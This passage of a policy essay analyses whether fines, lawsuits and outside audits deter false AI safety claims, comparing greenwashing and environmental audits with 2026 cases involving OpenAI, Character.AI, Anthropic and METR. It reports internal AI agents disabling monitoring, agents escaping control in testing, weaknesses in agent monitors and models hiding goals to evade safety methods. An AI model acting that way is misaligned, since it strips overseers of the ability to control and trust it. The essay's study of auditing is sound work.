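State investigators can learn things that customers can't. The California Attorney General's Office announced a legal demand for information from OpenAI in September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI has since admitted to the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. If both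 statements are accurate, the investigation revealed the scale of the problem but few of the facts needed to judge each incident.

Other states have focused on harm to users. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The state alleges, among other things, that the company falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe while ignoring warnings from its own experts (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). In September the state asked for a temporary injunction, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the case as still undecided. By the time California sued, at least eight other states had cases against OpenAI, according to Boone.

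In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of misrepresenting the service as safe and suitable for minors. Kentucky is asking for penalties, a permanent injunction and the company's profits from the alleged conduct. The state can point to particular children and read their conversations, which is the kind of evidence usually missing for a claim about biological weapons.

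Some assurances are too vague for such a case. PPC Land reports that Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's stated mission to ensure that advanced AI "benefits all of humanity". Courts often treat broad statements like this as opinions or boasts that buyers wouldn't take literally. They might treat OpenAI's description of Astra as the world's most aligned model the same way, but they wouldn't do so with a false statement that OpenAI ran 500 tests.

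Two smaller cases ended in settlements. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas accused Pieces Technologies, which sells AI that summarises patients' records, of advertising a probably inaccurate "severe hallucination rate" of below one in 100,000. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to disclose how it calculates such figures. That year the FTC also accused Evolv of exaggerating how well its AI-powered scanners find weapons in schools. Evolv paid nothing either, but had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

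A settlement does not establish that a claim was false. As of early December 2026, no court seems to have ruled that a frontier developer made a false safety claim. The lawsuits still cost developers money, take up management time and give customers a reason to ask questions, but nobody can yet say what the consequences of a proven lie would be.

### AI-washing and securities law

"AI-washing" means overstating how much a company or product uses AI. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements over such claims with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had said that it used its clients' data in a machine-learning system to choose investments, when it did not.

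Regulators have already punished false AI claims in such cases, but those claims were much easier to check than most safety claims. An investigator can look at a company's software and ask its engineers whether the advertised system exists.

The same securities laws cover safety claims that a reasonable investor would consider important. An investor who sues a company for fraud generally has to prove that it knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement, and that the statement caused a loss. The SEC doesn't have to prove a loss. These rules also apply when a private developer sells shares in a funding round.

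The rules are stricter when a company first offers shares to the public. Investors who bought shares in the offering can sue over an important false statement in the registration documents without proving that the company knew it was false. An AI developer that lists its shares therefore risks being sued over any important false safety statement in those documents, even one it believed.

Suppose a developer sells $50 billion of shares and its documents wrongly state that outside experts tested all its models for biological risks. If the shares fall 2% below the offer price when the truth comes out, investors could claim up to $1 billion. But the developer could reduce the damages by showing that something else caused part of the fall. And if investors hardly react to the news, as happens after most greenwashing allegations, they will have little loss to claim.

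Calling a safety statement an opinion only partly protects a company from liability. In a 2015 case against Omnicare, the US Supreme Court ruled that an honest opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. A company that said "We believe our models pose little risk" could therefore mislead investors if it had hardly tested the models and did not say so.

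| Law | Who must prove what | Proof needed before the claim? | Who may act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The state must show a materially false or misleading statement | No, but a statement must be reasonable to qualify for the good-faith exemption | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The state must show a violation | No, but developers must publish safety documents | The attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
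| EU, AI Act | The Commission must show a breach of duty, but can demand documents | Developers must assess severe risks | The Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, unfair competition law | The plaintiff, but the state can demand evidence for advertising claims | Not in general | State and local prosecutors; customers who lost money | $2,500 per violation, and courts can order changes |
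| US securities law, public offerings | Investors must show an important false statement, but not that the company knew | No, but other defendants, such as directors, can rely on a careful investigation | Investors who bought in the offering; the SEC separately | For investors' claims, losses up to the offer price |

### Does SB 53 reward silence?

Critics of SB 53 have objected, as Lyon and Maxwell's model would predict, that it discourages companies from discussing risk. If a misleading statement about catastrophic risk can cost a company $1 million and silence carries no penalty, its lawyers will tell staff to avoid the subject. A researcher who would have gone on a podcast and discussed the chance of losing control of a model may talk about something else, even though the public would have benefited from that discussion.

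However, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. In the invented example, this rules out the $55 million option of saying nothing. The company's best choice is then to publish both results, which is worth $50 million, compared with $45 million for publishing selectively. The good-faith exemption also protects a researcher who makes a reasonable prediction that turns out to be wrong.

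This is a good reply for the documents the law requires, but it doesn't cover podcasts, interviews or voluntary research papers. The required documents can also be vague. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details. They send their summaries of risks from models they use only internally to a state office, which keeps them confidential.

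SB 53 could also lead developers to promise less. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law basically requires a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A developer that promises ten tests and runs eight could face a penalty, even though it ran more tests than a developer that kept a promise to run five. The first developer therefore has a reason to promise fewer tests.

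The fines under SB 53 are probably too small on their own to discourage a large developer from disclosing incidents, but lawsuits under other laws could discourage it more. California's case against OpenAI draws partly on what OpenAI published about itself, including its report in October that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. A developer that kept quiet about such incidents would have given the state less evidence. Similarly, the companies that openly admitted missing their emissions targets were the ones that made the news. States could reduce this problem by seeking smaller penalties for incidents that a developer promptly disclosed and larger ones for incidents that it hid.

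## Judging whether an outside audit can be relied on

California's legislators dropped the requirement for independent audits from SB 53, but some developers now invite outside reviewers anyway. A hospital that reads "independent experts reviewed our safety claims" in a sales brochure has to judge whether those experts would have noticed a false claim and told anyone.

An auditor doesn't need to catch most lies to change a company's decision. In the invented example of the AI developer, lying breaks even at a 25% chance of exposure, and the chance without an auditor is 10%. Adding an auditor who would catch and report the lie one time in five raises the chance to 28%, so lying is no longer profitable. If the auditor would catch it only one time in ten, the chance is 19% and lying is still profitable.

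An outside audit is more likely to be reliable if the auditors can report bad news without losing income. They also need to see the evidence that would show the claim to be false, and they need an agreed standard for what counts as a pass. Someone who can act on the result has to read it, and the company has to face consequences if it fails the audit.

In the Paris laboratory market, certified labels raised donations, but a computer checked every label without error. Real auditors and certifiers make mistakes, and some environmental cases show how many.

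### Factories that paid their own auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have an outside environmental audit every year. Under the normal system, each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The auditor visited three times a year, measured its air and wastewater pollution, and reported to the state's pollution regulator, which could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity.

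Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, picked 233 at random for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The experiment ran for two years and changed several things at once:

- **Random assignment.** Factories could no longer choose their auditor, so they could not shop around for a lenient one.
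- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee from a common fund. It was high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- **Back-checks.** Independent engineers returned to a random 20% of the measuring points and took the same readings again.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

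The researchers also sent engineers to measure chimney emissions at factories audited under the old system. The auditors reported that 7% of the factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were making up numbers that would pass.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system wrongly reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false passes by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully at factories assigned to them than at factories that paid them, so they evidently knew how to measure pollution and had been choosing not to report it.

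Actual pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical difference between factories). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

Auditors under the old system reported at most about one in eight of the factories that broke the particulate limit. In the invented example, an AI auditor with that record would raise the chance of exposure from 10% to only about 21%, so the developer would still lie. An auditor that missed 80% fewer lies would raise the chance to about 84%.

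We can't tell from the experiment which change mattered most, because the same factories got all of them. Measurement was also easier than it often is for AI auditors, because an engineer can put a probe in a chimney and read off a number. Back-checks only work when a second expert can repeat the first one's measurement. That is possible for an AI model's error rate or resistance to jailbreaks, but much harder for a judgement about whether the model has hidden goals.

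More checking doesn't help much if violations go unpunished. In another experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, Duflo and colleagues had the regulator inspect some factories about twice as often. The inspectors found more violations, but the regulator rarely punished them, and average pollution hardly changed.

### Fake products and doubtful forests

Hardly anyone was checking products for Energy Star, the US government's label for efficient appliances. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that it had set up four fake companies and applied for the label for 20 products that didn't exist. Energy Star approved 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock, rejected two and did not respond about the other three. Real companies saw two of the fake manufacturers on Energy Star's list of partners and contacted them to buy their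 products.

The programme had mostly accepted manufacturers' own figures without checking them. From 2011, it required an accredited laboratory to test each product and a recognised certification body to review the results before the product could carry the label. Certifiers also have to retest a sample of products already on the market. Manufacturers still choose and pay the certifier, as Gujarat's factories did, but a manufacturer that cheats now risks being caught by a retest.

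Anyone could use the GAO's method to test an AI auditor. A developer could train a hidden flaw into a model, or plant a record of a broken safety rule in its own files, and see whether the auditor finds it. If the auditor misses 15 of 20 planted problems, customers should give little weight to a pass from that auditor.

Carbon credits had outside auditors, but the standard was weak. To earn credits, a forest project estimates how much forest would have been lost without it, then measures how much was actually lost. If a project predicts a loss of 1,000 hectares and 600 are cut down, it can sell credits for the carbon in the other 400. An auditor, whom the project usually chooses and pays, confirms that the project followed the certifier's rules. But if a similar unprotected forest of the same size nearby lost only 620 hectares, the project saved just 20, and 95% of its credits represent no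 forest saved. The auditor may still have applied the rules correctly, because the rules allowed the inflated prediction.

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West et al., 2023) compared certified forest projects with similar areas that had no project. For the 18 projects with enough data, only about 6% of the expected credits corresponded to real reductions in emissions. Verra, the largest certifier of such credits, disputed the method, and the result does depend on which areas count as similar.

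*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) combined studies covering 2,346 projects and about a fifth of all credits ever issued. It estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions. The share was 11% for efficient cookstoves, 25% for avoided deforestation and 68% for projects that destroy HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. HFC-23 projects are the easiest to audit because the factory can measure the gas it destroys and would probably have released it otherwise.

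Buyers spent less on carbon credits once these problems became widely known. Ecosystem Marketplace, which tracks the trade, valued sales of voluntary carbon credits at about $1.9 billion in 2022 and $723 million in 2023. Other economic changes may have contributed to the drop, and the number of credits that companies used to offset emissions fell much less than sales did. Still, good projects lost customers along with bad ones. Similarly, if a respected AI auditor approved a model that later helped someone commit an attack, other developers that had passed the same audit honestly would probably suffer too.

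### What an AI auditor could conclude

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI models still use public information and public products. Evaluators who get more access usually work under individual contracts that the public can't read, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluators publish.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an audit proves. The third column of the table gives an invented example of roughly what an auditor might say about a developer's claim that it paused work that violated its safety framework.

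| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor might conclude | Possible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides, usually about one system | "The documents we received are consistent with a pause." | Yes, at the peak of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information about the whole company, and less of its own word | "We chose which records to read and whom to interview, and they agree that work stopped." | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
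| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions | "We looked everywhere that the work could have continued and found none." | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out deception that matters | "Work stopped, and the company could not have hidden a serious breach from us." | No |

Audits at the two feasible levels are therefore better at finding exaggeration and carelessness than deliberate fraud. Volkswagen's cars passed official tests for years because their software detected when they were being tested. A developer determined to deceive an AAL-2 auditor could keep the incriminating discussion off the company's systems, and the auditor might never find out. This weakness matters less than it might seem, because many misleading claims come from people who believe them, and a fraud needs more people to keep quiet when it also has to fool an auditor.

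Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look beyond individual models. A developer can run a powerful model inside the company for months without selling it, and an auditor who tests only products would miss any harm it did. They suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse when those conditions change. For example, if an auditor approved a model's safeguards in May and the developer replaced one of the filters in June, the approval would no longer count.

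To keep auditors independent, the paper proposes standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It also recommends a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one for accountants in the United States. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more auditing, but they also propose rules that would restrict their own employers.

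### What outsiders see, and who pays them

Access for outside evaluators has improved quickly in 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it would give a team from METR "employee-like access". It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. It said evaluators need independence and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

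*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have laptops from Anthropic, space in its offices and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication but can still demand redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

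A METR review published five days after the announcement shows how much weaker the earlier terms were. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic didn't ask for any redactions, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and some details of method. It was helpful that the reviewers disclosed the veto, because readers could not otherwise have known from the published review that Anthropic had one.

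OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spend three weeks examining some of its internal systems. They found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. Back-checks like those in Gujarat would have covered this kind of claim.

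METR gets its money from donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. It doesn't take money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, though it does accept a lot of free use of the companies' models. This is a better arrangement than the one Gujarat's factories had with their auditors. But a law that required an audit of every large developer would probably need a more reliable source of money than donations, such as a levy that developers pay into a common fund.

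Even without fees, an evaluator such as METR depends on developers for access. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. An AI company can decline to invite an evaluator back, much as a factory owner in Gujarat could drop an auditor who reported too much pollution. Random assignment would remove most of that pressure, but it requires several qualified evaluators and a body with the power to assign them.

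### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This speedup matters for safety because a company whose models improve faster has less time to test each one and fix any problems it finds. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

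*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less confidence. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which could read both versions, calculated from the private report that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

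METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Later that month, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

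The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, and the public sentence may well have been true. But it left out the doubt in the private version, so readers would think the company was more comfortably below 2 than it believed. No customer or journalist could have discovered this from the public report. METR found it by comparing the two documents, which is fairly simple for anyone who has both.

It was also METR's second complaint about the subject. In May, METR criticised the February report partly because its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. A developer that expects the same reviewers to return has a reason to be more careful.

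METR also made its own estimate of the acceleration. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied staff numbers, computing power, employee surveys and benchmark scores for unreleased models. They did not use the unreleased models and had not asked to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

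Most of the METR team concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied partly on a combined score from many benchmarks, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the 1.9 figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included.

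Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, so readers know roughly what is missing.

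For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That is broader than the agreed categories it described in October, possibly because METR had started work in August. A customer should therefore check which terms applied to a particular audit rather than rely on the general announcement.

Two other details show how an invited evaluator differs from a regulator. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached any conclusion on this. Also, one member of the METR team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. This was sensible, though accountants' independence rules would probably require more than a second reviewer.

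The table compares these arrangements with the environmental ones.

| Audit | Who chose and paid the auditor | Access | Standard | Who saw the result | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | Full, but auditors often misreported | Legal pollution limits | The regulator | Possible closure, but few failures reported |
| Gujarat, new system | Random choice, common fund | Full, with back-checks | The same limits | The regulator | Possible closure |
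| Energy Star before 2011 | Usually no auditor | Manufacturers' own figures | Efficiency limits | The public saw the label | Loss of the label |
| Forest carbon credits | Usually the project | Project records and site visits | Certifier's rules, with room for inflated predictions | The public | Fewer credits to sell |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic invited METR, which takes no payment | Internal data and interviews, but no unreleased models | No settled method for measuring acceleration | The public saw the conclusions, but not most of the key evidence | Bad publicity |

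METR does well on independence from payment and on access, and it has already found a public statement that outsiders could not have challenged. The weakest part is that no fine or lost contract follows automatically when METR disagrees with Anthropic. A government or a large customer could change that by attaching consequences to the result. For example, a bank could sign a contract in which the developer guarantees its published safety statements and both sides accept an inside evaluator's finding as proof that one of them was false.

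METR's finding also required no new science, whereas its estimate of the acceleration depended on a good deal of judgement. If an evaluator has only a few weeks, comparing what a company tells the public with what it tells its staff is probably one of the best ways to use that time.

### A simulated market for evaluations

Evaluators often keep their test questions secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which this secrecy sometimes fails to make scores more trustworthy.

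The simulated market has six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. AI models play the developers, regulator and funders, while customers follow fixed rules. The simulation runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. In each round, developers divide their budgets among research, safety and product work, the evaluator publishes scores, and customers decide whether to switch.

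The researchers measured the gap between a model's benchmark score and how well it served the customers whose needs were closest to that benchmark. When they made all the tests private, the gap shrank on 10 of 13 benchmarks and grew on the other three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The growth happens because the simulated private tests weight skills slightly differently than intended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medical benchmark is meant to be 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, and a model scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning. Its score should be 57. If the secret questions happen to weight both equally, it scores 60, and a hospital will overestimate it. Nobody cheated, but keeping the questions secret made the problem harder for outsiders to notice.

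The simulation models how such a market might work and is not evidence of how real companies or customers behave. The researchers chose the benchmarks' weights and the customers' needs themselves, and they write that the simulation "predicts no real market". Which benchmarks get worse also depends on which others are in the set. The simulation still suggests that an auditor should check what a secret test measures as well as whether developers have seen it.

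In one simulated run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single month after a critical incident, and the regulator ordered an audit five months later. That figure is not a sound estimate of how much market share a real AI developer would lose through exposure, because the simulated customers left according to rules the programmers had written, whereas real Volkswagen buyers in Taiwan came back within a year.

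### Should governments require audits now?

Perhaps the best objection to compulsory audits is that nobody yet knows what the auditors should check. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies rarely make standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. The essay gives Cotra's personal views, but she is on METR's technical staff, so she has no obvious reason to play down the value of evaluators.

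If the AI industry adopted a poor standard early, as the carbon credit industry did, auditors would confirm that developers had followed it, developers would advertise the result, and both would then have reasons to resist changing it. This is a real danger for any standard that promises to certify a model as free of hidden goals, because of the limits of behavioural tests.

But a government could start instead by requiring auditors to check whether developers ran the tests they reported, kept the promises in their safety frameworks and described their internal findings fairly. Those checks need records and interviews more than new science. Auditors could also publish more of their evidence, which would help researchers develop the missing standards. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement, but this is an argument against heavy redaction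 at least as much as against compulsory audits.

A related objection is that a weak audit may be worse than none. Under the old audit system in Gujarat, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the particulate limit, and a regulator who believed them would have looked elsewhere for pollution. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

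Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but its reviews can still be useful. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the broader access, METR publicly disagreed with the company on a sensitive subject, which a captured auditor would be unlikely to do. Friendship could still soften its judgements on closer calls, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. One inexpensive safeguard, based on the Gujarat reform, would be for a second evaluator with the same access to redo a random fifth of the first one's work, including the parts the public can't see.

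Cost is a weaker objection to audits for the largest developers. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Even at $500,000 per person per year, that would cost about $265,000, roughly 1% of what the false claim earned in the invented example. A full audit covering misuse, security and other risks might cost 20 times as much, which a developer with billions in revenue could still afford. A small company might not be able to, which is a reason to require audits only from companies above a certain size, as SB 53 does with its penalties.

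The shortage of qualified people is more serious. If each of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index needed a team of six like the one at Anthropic, they would need 54 people in total, about twice the technical staff that METR lists. A law that took effect before enough people were trained might produce hurried audits from firms that had never tested a frontier model. Auditors also have little time, because developers often replace their models within months. METR published its review about 16 weeks after the date of the models it discussed. A government could phase in the requirement, starting with the few most advanced developers, and let auditors publish urgent findings before the full report.

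Each outsider with access to a developer's secrets could leak them or become a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

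Auditors can reduce this risk without giving up access. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and for unreleased models it limits the most sensitive details to the researchers directly involved, who use code names. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team read the most sensitive material, at the developer's offices. How much access an auditor needs also depends on the question. An auditor checking whether a company paused a project needs some dated messages and a few interviews, but doesn't need its own copy of the model.

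## Putting the estimates together for AI safety claims

If outsiders have a one-in-three chance of exposing a false claim, lying is unprofitable only if exposure costs the company more than three times what the claim earns. In the Paris laboratory market, the chance of a warning was one in three, and many sellers cheated anyway. The media reported 3 of 88 failed emissions targets, and at that rate the break-even cost of exposure is about 29 times the gain. This ratio is 1 divided by the chance of exposure, so it would rise to about 59 if journalists covered half as many failures.

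### What a $1 million fine can deter

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to the end of September 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Suppose a hypothetical developer of the same size makes a false safety claim that raises one quarter's revenue by 0.1%. The claim would add $17 million of sales and, at the same margin, about $2.6 million of profit. The actual profit would probably be larger, because the developer has already paid to train the model and extra sales add little to that cost.

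SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, so a developer certain to pay one maximum penalty would still gain about $1.6 million from the claim. At a one-in-three chance of exposure, it would take eight maximum penalties to make the claim unprofitable, and at a 3-in-88 chance, about 75. Even these figures overstate the law's deterrent effect, because they assume that the attorney general wins every case that becomes public, so most of the deterrence has to come from customers, investors or larger lawsuits.

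### Three false claims

The next examples use an invented developer worth $50 billion. Each false claim earns it $25 million, the same gain as in the earlier biological weapons example. The low case assumes a low chance of exposure and a small loss, and the high case a high chance and a large loss. All the chances and losses are assumptions, though some use a figure from the greenwashing studies.

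| False claim | Case | Chance of exposure (assumed) | Loss if exposed (assumed) | Expected loss | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is safe for children | Low | 30% | $30 million | $9 million | Yes |
| The chatbot is safe for children | High | 80% | $1 billion | $800 million | No |
| The developer followed its safety framework | Low | 10% | $10 million | $1 million | Yes |
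| The developer followed its safety framework | High | 64% | $170 million | $109 million | No |
| The model has no dangerous hidden goals | Low | 0.1% | $1 billion | $1 million | Yes |
| The model has no dangerous hidden goals | High | 5% | $8.5 billion | $425 million | No |

For all three claims, lying is profitable in the low case but not in the high case, so the ranges are too wide to settle whether it is profitable for any of them. We can still use the ranges to find which of the two terms matters more by changing one at a time.

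For the claim about children, whether lying is profitable depends mainly on the size of the loss from exposure. Outsiders can pose as children and parents can read conversations, so even the low estimate of the chance of exposure is 30%. If exposure costs only $30 million, an 80% chance gives an expected loss of $24 million, and the lie is barely profitable. If exposure costs $1 billion, a 30% chance gives an expected loss of $300 million, which is more than enough to deter the lie.

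The $1 billion figure comes from Character.AI, the chatbot company that filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company had faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors (Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026)). State attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that it had marketed its product as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks" (Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)).

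That is still an allegation, and the lawsuits were not the company's only problem. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Dupré also mentions significant revenue struggles. But even if a false claim accounted for only a tenth of a $1 billion loss, the expected loss at a 30% chance of exposure would be $30 million, and the lie would still be unprofitable. A small company that sells one product to teenagers should therefore worry about this claim even if Character.AI failed mostly for other reasons.

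The size of the loss is also the most important estimate for the claim about the safety framework. If the loss is $10 million, which would cover a few maximum SB 53 penalties, legal fees and some lost customers, lying is profitable even if exposure is certain. The high case assumes a loss of $170 million, or 0.34% of the developer's value, which is the average percentage loss after campaigners allege greenwashing. At that loss, lying is profitable only if the chance of exposure is below about 15%.

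Whether the chance is that low depends mainly on how many people know. In the earlier invented example, it was about 10% a year with five people and 64% with 50. OpenAI seems to have faced no penalty by early December over the Midas Project's accusation, which it disputes. This suggests that public exposure may do a developer very little harm. A developer that skips promised tests may also release its model sooner, so it can gain from breaking the promise even if no customer reads the framework.

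Whether a penalty deters a false claim about hidden goals depends mostly on the chance of exposure. If that chance is 0.1%, even a loss of $8.5 billion gives an expected loss of only $8.5 million, which is too little to deter the claim. A loss that large would be 17% of the developer's value, about the share DWS lost when news of the investigations broke. If the chance is 5%, a loss of $1 billion gives an expected loss of $50 million, which is enough. Because a company can't lose more than it is worth, no penalty would deter this developer if the chance of exposure is below 0.05%.

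The chance that a false safety claim is exposed could fall as models improve. Anthropic told investors that its models are getting better at evading certain safety methods, for example by hiding their goals, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A developer in this position usually doesn't know whether its claim is true, so it isn't exactly lying, and the expected loss mainly gives it a reason to check. If that loss is $1 million, the developer has little financial reason to spend $5 million looking for a hidden goal.

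### How well the green evidence transfers

| Feature | Green claims | AI safety claims | What it means for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking by buyers | Rarely possible | Possible for error rates, rarely for severe risks | The evidence on buyers transfers well for severe risks |
| Who is harmed | Mostly people other than the buyer | Mostly others for weapons, often the customer for data leaks | It transfers better for weapons than for leaks |
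| Reward for announcements | Better press and ratings | Possibly a higher share price | Developers may also profit from promises before anyone can check them |
| Life of the product | Often years | Often months | Exposure may come too late to affect sales |
| Agreed measure | Emissions in tonnes | None for safety as a whole | False AI claims are harder to prove |
| Number of sellers | Thousands | About nine leading developers | Each gets more attention, but customers have fewer alternatives |
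| Severe harm | Often builds up over years | Could happen in one incident before exposure | A penalty may come too late |
| People who see more than the public | Some staff | Many staff and some large customers | Exposure is more likely if they talk |

The similarities to greenwashing matter most for AI safety claims about severe risks to strangers. The greenwashing evidence would probably underestimate the reaction to a data leak, which hurts the customer directly.

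It is less certain that the rewards are similar. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The shares opened about 7% higher (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed 15.86% higher, raising the company's value by about $190 billion to $1.42 trillion (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*).

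The Nasdaq index rose 1.45% that day, so the abnormal return was about 14.4% if Anthropic's shares normally move in line with the index. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) also reports a gain of 10.98% on the previous trading day, before the announcement. That earlier gain makes the abnormal return much less remarkable.

At the same time, Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The shares had also fallen below their offer price the week before, which 정 thinks attracted bargain hunters. Alphabet, which competes with Anthropic, gained 7.4% that day. We therefore can't tell how much of the $190 billion was a reward for the safety promise, if any of it was. If investors did pay for the promise, they did so before anyone could check whether Anthropic would keep it.

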